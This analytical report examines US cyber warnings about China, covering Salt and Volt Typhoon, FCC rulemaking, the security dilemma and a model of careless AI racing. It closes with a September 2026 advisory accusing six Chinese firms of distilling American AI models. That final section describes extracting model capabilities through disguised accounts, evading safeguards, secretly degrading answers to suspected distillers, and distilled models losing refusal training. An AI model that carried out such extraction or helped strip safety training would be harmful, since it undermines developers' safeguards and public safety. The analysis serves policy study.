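The first result was technical guidance for carriers, which CISA and the FBI published with agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand on the day of the December 2024 briefing. The agencies recommended basic steps, including logging network activity, listing every device, encrypting traffic and changing default passwords. Officials also advised government employees to call and text through encrypted services, which keep conversations private even if someone has broken into the carrier's network. Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the steps would make a similar hack harder for China or any other nation. He expected the hackers to try again after the carriers removed them.

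The government soon gave up its main inquiry into what had gone wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts in the Department of Homeland Security, investigated major hacks and published its findings. In 2024 it put much of the blame for a Chinese theft of American officials' email on avoidable mistakes by Microsoft. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the board was in the early stages of its Salt Typhoon review when the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The department dismissed all of its advisory committees at the same time, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources and focus on national security, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025). The dismissal ended an investigation that might have shown how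 far the carriers were at fault, but because it was part of a wider cut, it does not show that anyone wanted to protect them.

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC tried to force carriers to act by ruling that a 1994 wiretapping law required them to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The commission wrote that carriers would probably fail to meet this duty unless they took basic precautions such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication. Leaving known flaws unrepaired would also seem to fall short, it said. In the same vote, the FCC proposed rules requiring a much wider range of companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

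CISA and its partners returned to the technical problem in August 2025 with the advisory on espionage. They named China in the title but avoided "Salt Typhoon" and other nicknames "to focus on the behavior, not the alias", as CISA explained. They described hackers who got into the large routers that carry traffic between networks and to customers, and changed the routers' software and settings to stay hidden. Carriers often find these routers hard to monitor. CISA urged network defenders to search for the intruders and follow the advisory's instructions.

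On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw its January ruling and the proposed rules. The majority said that the 1994 law covers interception inside a carrier's switching premises rather than the security of its whole network, and that the commission could not enforce the law without first adopting proper rules. It also objected that the previous commission had acted without public comment and made the same vague demands of every carrier, large or small. It added that carriers had by then agreed to improve their security voluntarily. The dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), called such promises "handshake agreements without teeth". Gomez had proposed a bipartisan effort to write better rules, with public comment, but her colleagues declined. Their refusal suggests that they objected to binding requirements as well as to the legal flaws in the January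 ruling.

Efforts to punish China also stalled. The Treasury Department sanctioned one Chinese company over the campaign in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, a spy agency, to avoid endangering a trade truce. Reuters said in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* that it could not immediately verify the report. In Axios's *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), a US official said the administration sought good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security".

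Later Reuters reporting makes the account more plausible. According to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, the administration shelved a ban on China Telecom's US operations and a proposed ban on selling routers from TP-Link, a company with Chinese origins. Two sources said that after the trade truce, leaders told the Commerce Department staff who handle foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia".

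In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in response to Salt Typhoon. The bill would set up a working group of companies and agencies, including CISA, inside the Commerce Department. The group would write security practices for the industry within 18 months of the bill's passage and let carriers earn a certificate from independent assessors. Both the practices and the certificate would be voluntary. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, quotes Cruz's objection to "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated".

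Warner had asked for more in November 2025, when he and Wyden called for mandatory minimum standards. After the FCC's vote a week later, he said that voluntary measures alone "have not been sufficient" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). He may have settled for what a Republican committee chairman would support. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on November 18, 2026, but Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January, boycotted the session. Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*, considers the bill's fate uncertain.

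### Attention, money, rules and repairs

The claim that naming China gets results is best supported when the result is attention. Salt Typhoon led to official briefings, congressional hearings and warnings from several countries. But the attacker's identity may matter less than the victims', since few hacks reach a presidential candidate's phone. The attention also faded, and Starks reports that some cyber officials blame public apathy for the loss of momentum toward security rules. About a year after the news broke, the main proposal at a Senate hearing was more information sharing, according to CyberScoop's *The Congressional remedy for Salt Typhoon*.

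Federal spending focused more on China than on the weaknesses the hackers had used. Congress paid to remove Chinese equipment that had not let the hackers in. According to Axios, the annual defense bill included millions of dollars for U.S. Cyber Command to expand its own operations. That same year, CISA, which helps carriers defend themselves, lost much of its staff.

At the FCC, binding rules about foreign adversaries outlasted the general duty to secure a network. When the commission withdrew that duty, it pointed to its new rules against equipment-testing laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries and said it preferred measures that "target specific adversaries and threats". It had also required undersea cable operators to adopt cybersecurity plans, so it did not reject every general requirement. Gomez replied that none of these measures would have prevented Salt Typhoon.

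The carriers did make some repairs. Their trade associations told the FCC that companies had sped up the installation of security updates, tightened access to their systems, cut unnecessary connections and searched harder for intruders. These steps are useful and match what the agencies had recommended. But the evidence comes largely from associations that wanted the FCC to drop its ruling, and they described what "some" carriers had done "where practical". The FCC conceded in November 2025 that hackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses. Without a common standard, the public cannot tell which carriers have fixed which weaknesses.

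Machtinger said the companies that worked with the FBI and CISA early had done best at limiting the damage. If he is right, knowledge of the attacker helped, because the agencies could tell carriers how this group operated and where to look. But the agencies could share that knowledge privately, so this does not show that publicly accusing China led to more repairs. Companies that ask for help early may also have better security teams to begin with.

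### Why so little became binding

Industry lobbying is one explanation for the reversal. Three trade associations representing wireless, cable and broadband companies petitioned the FCC in February 2025 to drop the ruling it had adopted a month earlier. The commission agreed and repeated many of their arguments. The petition may not have changed any votes, since Carr had already dissented from the ruling in January. He and other Republicans favored lighter regulation, and Warner's office recalled that Republicans in Congress had overturned earlier FCC cybersecurity rules in 2017. Lobbying and support for deregulation both favored dropping the ruling, so the record does not show how much each contributed.

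Diplomacy explains what happened to the sanctions better than it explains what happened to the rules. Punishing a Chinese ministry could have ended the trade truce, but Beijing would have had little reason to object to a rule requiring Verizon to change its passwords. The trade associations had also filed their petition eight months before the truce. The Trump administration's policies don't explain everything either, because CISA began withholding its 2022 report under President Biden.

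The China framing may have made some difference, since it gave carriers a reason to present themselves as victims and drew money toward replacing Chinese equipment. But Gomez and Warner also named a foreign adversary when they argued for binding standards, so the framing was used on both sides. Secure by Design is a rough comparison. It named no country and still depended on voluntary promises, so leaving China out would probably not have produced binding rules either.

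Martin's comparison with Britain also suggests that the US lacks the regulation it needs. Parliament required British carriers to improve their security after the carriers themselves had asked for a law. They told the government that it could no longer rely on companies to pay for security voluntarily in a highly competitive industry.

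## How a defensive warning can feed a rivalry

CISA has no power to attack anyone, so the claim that its warnings feed a rivalry with China needs an explanation. Scholars of international relations have long studied how countries alarm each other by protecting themselves, and a simple mathematical model shows how hostility could make AI developers less careful. Both ideas apply to CISA only in part. The agency's own work threatens nobody, but it co-signs its warnings with an agency that does break into Chinese networks, and it can't control how politicians, companies or Beijing interpret or use them.

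### The security dilemma

Countries often can't protect themselves without appearing to threaten others, who then respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this problem, called the security dilemma, can trap two countries that would both prefer to be left alone. Britain once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack.

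Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether anyone can tell the two apart. If a dollar spent on defense offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, rivals can probably avoid an arms race. If striking first brings a big advantage, even a peaceful country may attack in a crisis because it fears the other side is about to. When defense is distinguishable from attack, a country can make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe, for example by relying on forts, which can't cross a border. Jervis thought that a clear difference of this kind "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma.

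| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defense look alike | The most dangerous case: arming for safety threatens others, and striking first pays | Some danger remains, but rivals can often both feel safe |
| Attack and defense look different | Countries can protect themselves without threatening others, but aggression may still succeed | The safest case: defense works and threatens nobody |

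In practice, many weapons are ambiguous. Jervis quotes a Spanish diplomat of the 1930s who thought a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on "which end of it you are looking at". He also quotes the British foreign secretary's reply that practical people can recognize the clear cases even without a sharp line.

Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities is close to a clear case of an offensive weapon. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a hidden login at a power company depends on surprise because it becomes useless once the company finds it. The hackers stayed in some networks for at least five years, which also suggests that attackers have the advantage in this field.

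### When defenders break in

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that two countries that mean each other no harm will still often find it prudent to get into each other's systems. According to a review in Lawfare, a national security publication, a country that wants to be able to attack a network has to get into it in advance, and a country that wants the best possible defense has to get into its rivals' networks to see what they are preparing. Governments therefore break in whenever they can, while treating every break-in they suffer as a threat.

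One of Buchanan's cases comes from a document that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to the press. The NSA's network defenders wanted to know more about a group of Chinese hackers they were dealing with, so they asked colleagues who break into foreign networks for help. Those colleagues got into machines that the hackers were using as stepping stones, watched them at work, and traced them to five computers from which the group launched its operations. They found source code for the group's tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could use such intelligence to recognize and block the next attack.

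The purpose was defensive, but a Chinese technician who found Americans inside those five computers would have had no way of knowing that, or of knowing whether they would later delete everything. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, notes in its review of the book that once an intruder is inside, their intentions are nearly impossible to determine and can change overnight.

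Buchanan thinks the danger of a crisis is greatest when an intrusion could directly enable an attack. American officials treated Volt Typhoon as worse than Salt Typhoon for the same reason.

### What CISA can and cannot make clear

CISA's own work is very easy to recognize as defensive. Jervis counted fortifications and systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive, and a repaired American firewall can't shut down anything in China. Some of the work even makes China safer. When CISA gets a manufacturer to fix a flaw, Chinese customers can install the update too, and American spies lose a way into their networks. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, an online summary of Buchanan's book, lists stronger basic defenses and the disclosure of unknown flaws among his remedies for the dilemma, and both are close to CISA's daily work.

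Jervis himself raised the objection that strong defenses can free a country to attack. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, France could no longer march in, and the countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their foreign policies. Chinese planners might see CI Fortify, the program that prepares utilities to run in isolation, in a similar way. If sabotage can't cut power to a military base, the United States has one less reason to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

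But the only way to reassure Beijing on this point would be to leave American water and power systems exposed. Resilience also reduces the pressure to act quickly. Jervis argued that countries able to survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does, instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign as vulnerable countries must. A president who expects the power grid to survive has less reason to attack Chinese networks early in a crisis.

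CISA's joint advisories are harder for Beijing to interpret. Most of the warnings about China carry the NSA's name as well as CISA's, so a Chinese official can't tell whether a technical detail came from a victim's server in Guam or from American hacking of a Chinese computer. The agencies had an innocent source for Volt Typhoon, because their teams had worked inside the victims' networks, but Beijing has only their word for it. The partnership gives CISA better evidence but makes its civilian role less clear.

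Easterly went beyond a defensive warning when she recommended holding China's infrastructure at risk. Other people can also use the intrusions CISA warns about to argue for such measures, as Mike Waltz did when he called for offensive action.

### A model of careless racing

The security dilemma explains why rivals arm, but not how much caution they give up as they do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to study this loss of caution among teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

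Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is for a rival to win safely. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

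Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader picks a safety level *s*, and the follower has two choices:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It then wins the race and expects about *s* − Δ.

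The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing the race, so it chooses exactly that limit:

*s* = lead / enmity, or 1 if the lead is greater than the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. An enmity of 0.5 lowers the chance to 60 percent, and an enmity of 0.2 lowers it to zero. The table also shows results for a smaller and a larger lead.

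| Chance of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Lead of 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The leader in this model cuts its precautions because the follower would otherwise gamble and overtake it, not because the leader is reckless. The more the follower hates to lose (its enmity), the more readily it gambles. Only the ratio of enmity to the size of the lead matters, so halving the enmity does exactly as much good as doubling the lead.

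Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 50 percent if neither team knows even its own capability. The average is about 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. Total ignorance is always safest in their model, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks.

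The ranking of the other two conditions depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the same two teams face no risk if they know nothing, a 56 percent risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42 percent risk if everything is public. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy between moderately hostile rivals in this example. An official statement that Chinese developers had nearly caught up would affect this part of the model, but CISA's typhoon advisories don't, because they contain nothing about who is ahead in AI.

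### How far to trust the model

None of these percentages is a forecast. Nobody knows how many months of work a lead of 0.2 represents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could easily disagree about which of them is leading.

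Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications in their model. Every team has the same enmity toward every other, whereas a real American company may feel differently about a Chinese rival than about a domestic one. Teams' capabilities are either known exactly or not at all. The teams also make their final choices immediately, without the months they would spend watching and reacting to each other in a real race.

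Other assumptions are just as questionable. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but commenters in a LessWrong forum discussion titled *AI arms race* objected that a developer may need some safety for its product to work at all. One of them suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model also assumes that every team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are, but a company that thinks misalignment is a myth might skip precautions without any enmity toward anyone.

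The model is still useful for predicting the direction of effects. If safety work slows development and the winner gets nearly all the benefits, more hostility and a closer race both make disaster more likely. In that case, CISA's warnings matter to AI safety only if they change how hostile the rivals are or how close the race is.

### Legislators and developers

Congress funds AI and writes its rules. A senator who has heard that Chinese hackers could poison the water supply may decide that China must not get advanced AI first, and vote for subsidies or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China called for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Such proposals could have many causes, including trade disputes, the military balance and industry lobbying. CISA's influence on them is probably small, but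 nobody has measured it.

Developers could respond more directly. The head of an AI company who reads about Volt Typhoon might conclude that a Chinese victory would be worse than she had thought, which is a rise in enmity. But many of her closest competitors are American, and a warning about Chinese hackers gives her no new reason to fear losing to them.

The same warning could also protect her lead. If it persuades her to lock down her company's servers, Chinese spies can't steal its models and catch up without doing the work. If better security doubles her lead from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent. But if the warning also doubles enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the chance goes back up to 80 percent. For AI safety, then, the best security warning gets companies to guard their models without convincing them that losing the race would be a catastrophe.

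Beijing could react as well. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they urge the United States not to provoke a race. If they are right, American hostility could create a determined competitor where there isn't one now. Chinese officials' response to the Volt Typhoon warnings gives some idea of how they take such messages.

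### Beijing's public denials

In April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published *Volt Typhoon* (2024), the first of three reports that call the hacking group an American invention. The center's analysts searched a public database for 29 malicious files that Microsoft and the Western agencies had linked to the group. They found 13, which led them to five internet addresses that also appeared in a security company's report on a ransomware gang called Dark Power. They concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal gang than a Chinese state group. China's foreign ministry repeated the conclusion the same day, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

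The technical argument is weak. Unrelated programs can contact the same internet addresses, and Volt Typhoon's hackers rarely use malicious software, so a handful of files is poor evidence of who they are. The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* reports that ThreatMon, the company that wrote the Dark Power report, said the Chinese center had mischaracterized its work. According to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*, Trellix, another security company, also objected to the campaign of denial, and one of its researchers called the campaign a likely attempt to manipulate how the public sees Chinese threats.

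The rest of the April report is about money. It points out that the House hearing of January 31, 2024 took place just before the president's budget was due, and accuses the heads of CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the White House cyber office of "Begging for Money". It also notes that the next budget proposal gave CISA $3 billion, an increase of $103 million, and that Microsoft and Lumen had won defense contracts. This is a harsher version of the American complaint about threat inflation, but an agency's interest in a larger budget doesn't make its claims false.

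The second report, in July 2024, added a motive. According to CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster, the report claimed that American agencies had used the invented group to frighten Congress into extending Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. This is also a claim about how warnings influence legislators, though CGTN's account treats the danger as imaginary.

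CVERC's October report, *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), comes closest to describing a security dilemma. US Cyber Command sends teams abroad to search allied countries' networks for intruders, with the host's consent, and calls these missions "hunt forward". CVERC described the same missions as reconnaissance and infiltration around America's adversaries. It also cited leaked documents in which the NSA used the word "pre-position" for planting back doors in network equipment on its way to foreign customers, and asked who was really pre-positioning in the world's infrastructure.

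Some of these complaints about American hacking have a sound basis, and Buchanan draws on similar leaked documents, but the complaints don't show that Volt Typhoon is fictitious. The April report treats Easterly as part of the same conspiracy as the head of the NSA, which suggests that Beijing gives CISA little credit for its defensive role. However, the three reports are propaganda for foreign readers, and what a government publishes in English is poor evidence of what its leaders fear.

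### The Geneva meeting

*In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (The Wall Street Journal, April 2025) offers a better clue. It describes a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024 between Chinese officials and the outgoing Biden administration. The Americans told the Chinese that pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was more dangerous than Beijing seemed to understand, and that Washington could treat it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted President Xi Jinping knew everything the hackers were doing.

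Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible, but most of the American delegation took his remarks as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably say this only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. The Chinese embassy did not answer the Journal's specific questions about the meeting and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander China".

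The account depends on how current and former American officials, most of them unnamed, interpreted remarks that one of them called "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The security expert Bruce Schneier gave his post about it a suitably cautious title, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025). Still, the account fits the technical evidence far better than the claim that a ransomware gang was behind Volt Typhoon.

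If the account is right, Chinese officials knew the campaign was theirs while CVERC was calling it a fabrication. In that case, their public outrage was a tactic and is poor evidence of whether CISA's warnings frightened them. The grievance Wang raised in private was about Taiwan. He may have been describing a real security dilemma, in which Washington arms Taiwan to protect it, Beijing sees the arms as a threat and prepares to hit American infrastructure, and Washington strengthens its own forces in reply. But CISA's advisories play little part in that dilemma and can't have started it, because the hackers were already at work in 2019 and the first advisory appeared in 2023.

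This is evidence against the claim that CISA's warnings are an important cause of the rivalry, though it does not rule out a smaller effect. Public accusations may make it harder for either government to compromise and may strengthen Chinese officials who already want a confrontation. But the three Chinese reports mostly use the warnings to discredit the American agencies rather than to justify expanding China's cyber forces.

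### Whether public warning deters

Supporters of public warnings say the warnings deter sabotage. They might do this by shaming China or making it fear punishment, or by helping utilities find the hackers, so that sabotage no longer looks likely to succeed.

Volt Typhoon continued its attacks after the public disclosures. In late August 2024, more than a year after the first advisory, researchers linked the group to attacks through a previously unknown flaw in Versa Director, a network management program (The Hacker News, 2024). The group's Silent Train network was still in use in October 2026. The disclosures did hinder the group, since it lost its router botnet, and unknown flaws are harder to obtain than the old ones it had been using.

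Stopping the intrusions is different from deterring an attack, however. The hackers could go on collecting passwords for years while China's leaders decided that using them was too risky. There has been no war over Taiwan and no known sabotage, but that could be because deterrence worked or because China never intended to attack in peacetime.

The argument about the harm of staying silent is more convincing. Before the first advisory, the hackers had spent years in networks whose owners did not know what to look for, and a small water company has little chance of finding an intruder nobody has told it about.

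Silence could also make the security dilemma worse. If unwarned utilities can't keep intruders out, the NSA has a stronger reason to break into Chinese networks to learn what China is planning, and Beijing can't tell such a break-in from preparation for an attack. An American president who first learned of hidden Chinese access to the power grid during a standoff over Taiwan might take it for the start of a war. Because the agencies found and announced the access in peacetime, the two governments had time to discuss it in Geneva.

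CISA can warn utilities without also threatening retaliation. Utilities need to know how the hackers work and why someone might want to shut a utility down in a war, and only a public warning can reach thousands of them. The threat of retaliation is meant for Beijing, and American diplomats delivered it privately in Geneva. Leaving that threat to diplomats and the military could give China less reason to see CISA as part of an attack.

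## The September 2026 advisory against six Chinese AI companies

CISA extended its warnings about China to the AI industry on September 8, 2026. In a joint advisory, AA26-251A (2026), it joined the NSA and the FBI in accusing six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models. The agencies had used the same format to warn about Volt Typhoon's break-ins, but the central accusation here was that the companies had asked American models millions of questions, often through disguised accounts, and trained their own models on the answers.

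### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the standard account in a 2015 paper, which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner cited in her Senate testimony on the misuse of American models (Toner, 2026).

In the original method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. Suppose a teacher assigns a photograph a 70 percent chance of showing a cat, 25 percent a dog and 5 percent a truck. An ordinary label would be just "cat", while the probabilities also show that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. If *p* is the teacher's probability for each answer and *q* is the student's, training reduces the sum of −*p* log *q* over all answers, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the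 teacher's.

Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only the text it writes. They can still distill it by collecting questions and answers and training a student model to write the same answers, but this takes a great many examples. If the chatbot also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make faster and cheaper versions. Allwork.Space's *What Is AI Model Distillation* (2026) calls distillation a standard tool of AI research. Even the advisory's announcement, carried in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, calls it "a valid training method".

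The objection is to distilling someone else's model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Distillation itself is not illegal, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

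### What the agencies alleged

The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had taken billions of tokens, or fragments of words, from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and said it had saved the companies time and money.

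DeepSeek received the most attention. In January 2025, it startled investors with a strong model, R1, and a reported training cost of only $5.6 million for an earlier model, V3. The agencies called that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. MiniMax moved its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

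The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies had called Volt Typhoon's hackers "state-sponsored", but they called these companies "China-based", which describes only their location. That distinction is easy to lose, as in CyberScoop's headline, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

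The agencies asked American AI companies to take three steps immediately:

1. Detect the campaigns by looking for unusual prompts, accounts and traffic, such as a new account that uses its full allowance at once.
2. Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Share intelligence with other AI developers, cloud companies and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look ordinary to each of them.

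Altering answers is the most contentious step. SecureWorld reports that companies would not tell the suspected customers, who could otherwise notice the change and switch accounts. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. Mistakes are likely because, according to Lawfare, the Chinese resellers that the agencies describe also serve students, professors, software developers and hobbyists. A chemistry professor in Shanghai who buys access through a reseller could be mistaken for part of a distillation campaign.

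### A lead instead of a water supply

The agencies described the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". MeriTalk reported that Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", and that he told a conference in Washington the next day that cyberattacks could disrupt water, energy, transportation and communications.

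These harms differ because a technological lead is relative. If hackers shut down a water utility, its customers suffer no matter who did it or how good China's water system is. An American lead would shrink even if DeepSeek made an honest discovery. Protecting that lead means trying to keep Chinese companies behind, whereas CISA can protect a pump in Guam without making anyone in China worse off. The advisory is therefore harder to present to Beijing as purely defensive than anything CISA published about Volt Typhoon. American developers also learn from it that their rivals are catching up. In the race model, that could tempt a leader to take less care, although a successful defense would protect the lead.

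If the advisory didn't name China, its technical advice would still apply, because the same monitoring would catch an unauthorized distiller in Canada or California. But the stated reason for the advice would no longer hold. Nobody would call it a threat to American leadership if a California startup copied Claude in the same way, though Anthropic might sue for breach of contract.

The advisory uses threat framing but falls well short of securitization, because the agencies asked companies to take voluntary steps and claimed no exceptional powers. They did describe the campaigns using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. SecureWorld takes this as a sign that the government wants the campaigns seen as an adversary's operation, not a business dispute.

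AI companies and other US officials had talked about AI this way before CISA did. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation earlier in 2026, and in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue, according to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. By early August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said Washington increasingly viewed the competition "less as a matter of innovation, and more as one of national security".

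The advisory supports the premise that officials will apply the China message to AI, but it does not show that CISA's earlier warnings caused them to, because the companies and the White House did so first. CISA and its partners added technical detail and some of the trust that readers place in CISA because its warnings about routers are usually right.

### Where safety comes in

The Frontier Model Forum had already made a safety argument against distillation in February 2026, when it warned that adversarial distillation could let malicious users copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. For example, an American company may train its model to refuse to help with a biological weapon. A second model trained only on the first model's answers about programming would learn to program, but its training data would contain no refusals.

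The agencies did not make this argument in their executive summary. They mentioned safeguards only as barriers that Chinese companies evade to reach American models, and did not discuss whether the resulting Chinese models have safeguards. Kratsios had raised the loss of guardrails in April, but he meant guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios. Those guardrails have little to do with weapons or misalignment.

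According to SecureWorld, the agencies distinguished safety researchers and outside evaluators from suspected distillers, and advised companies to tell these researchers and evaluators about changes to the answers. This exception matters because an evaluator who unknowingly tests altered answers may draw the wrong conclusions about a model. But a company can inform only the researchers it recognizes, and a graduate student who sends a model 50,000 questions to find out when it deceives its users could easily look like a distiller.

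### Checking the agencies' list

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, before most of those models existed.

| American model | Released | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
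| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not official product names. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025. At most three of the twelve models could therefore have helped train the original R1.

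Later versions explain some of the mismatch. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in late May 2025, which could have learned from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, but probably not from Claude Sonnet 4, which had come out six days earlier. DeepSeek also kept the V3 name for later models, and V3.2, released in December 2025, could have learned from all twelve models on the list. The agencies may have recorded a real campaign that lasted through most of 2025 and given it the wrong end date. But most of the listed models came out too late to have contributed to the original R1, which startled investors in January 2025.

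The evidence about cost has a similar weakness. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek said the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that people misused the figure, but it would leave out those development costs whether or not DeepSeek used distillation, so the omission is not evidence of distillation.

Several other entries look careless. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax could have used it for a later version, M2.1. The list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", which is Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a license that lets anyone download, modify and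 build on it, so Moonshot would not have needed a disguised account to use it.

The period the agencies gave for StepFun, late 2025 to early 2026, fits the models on its list better. The newest is GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models.

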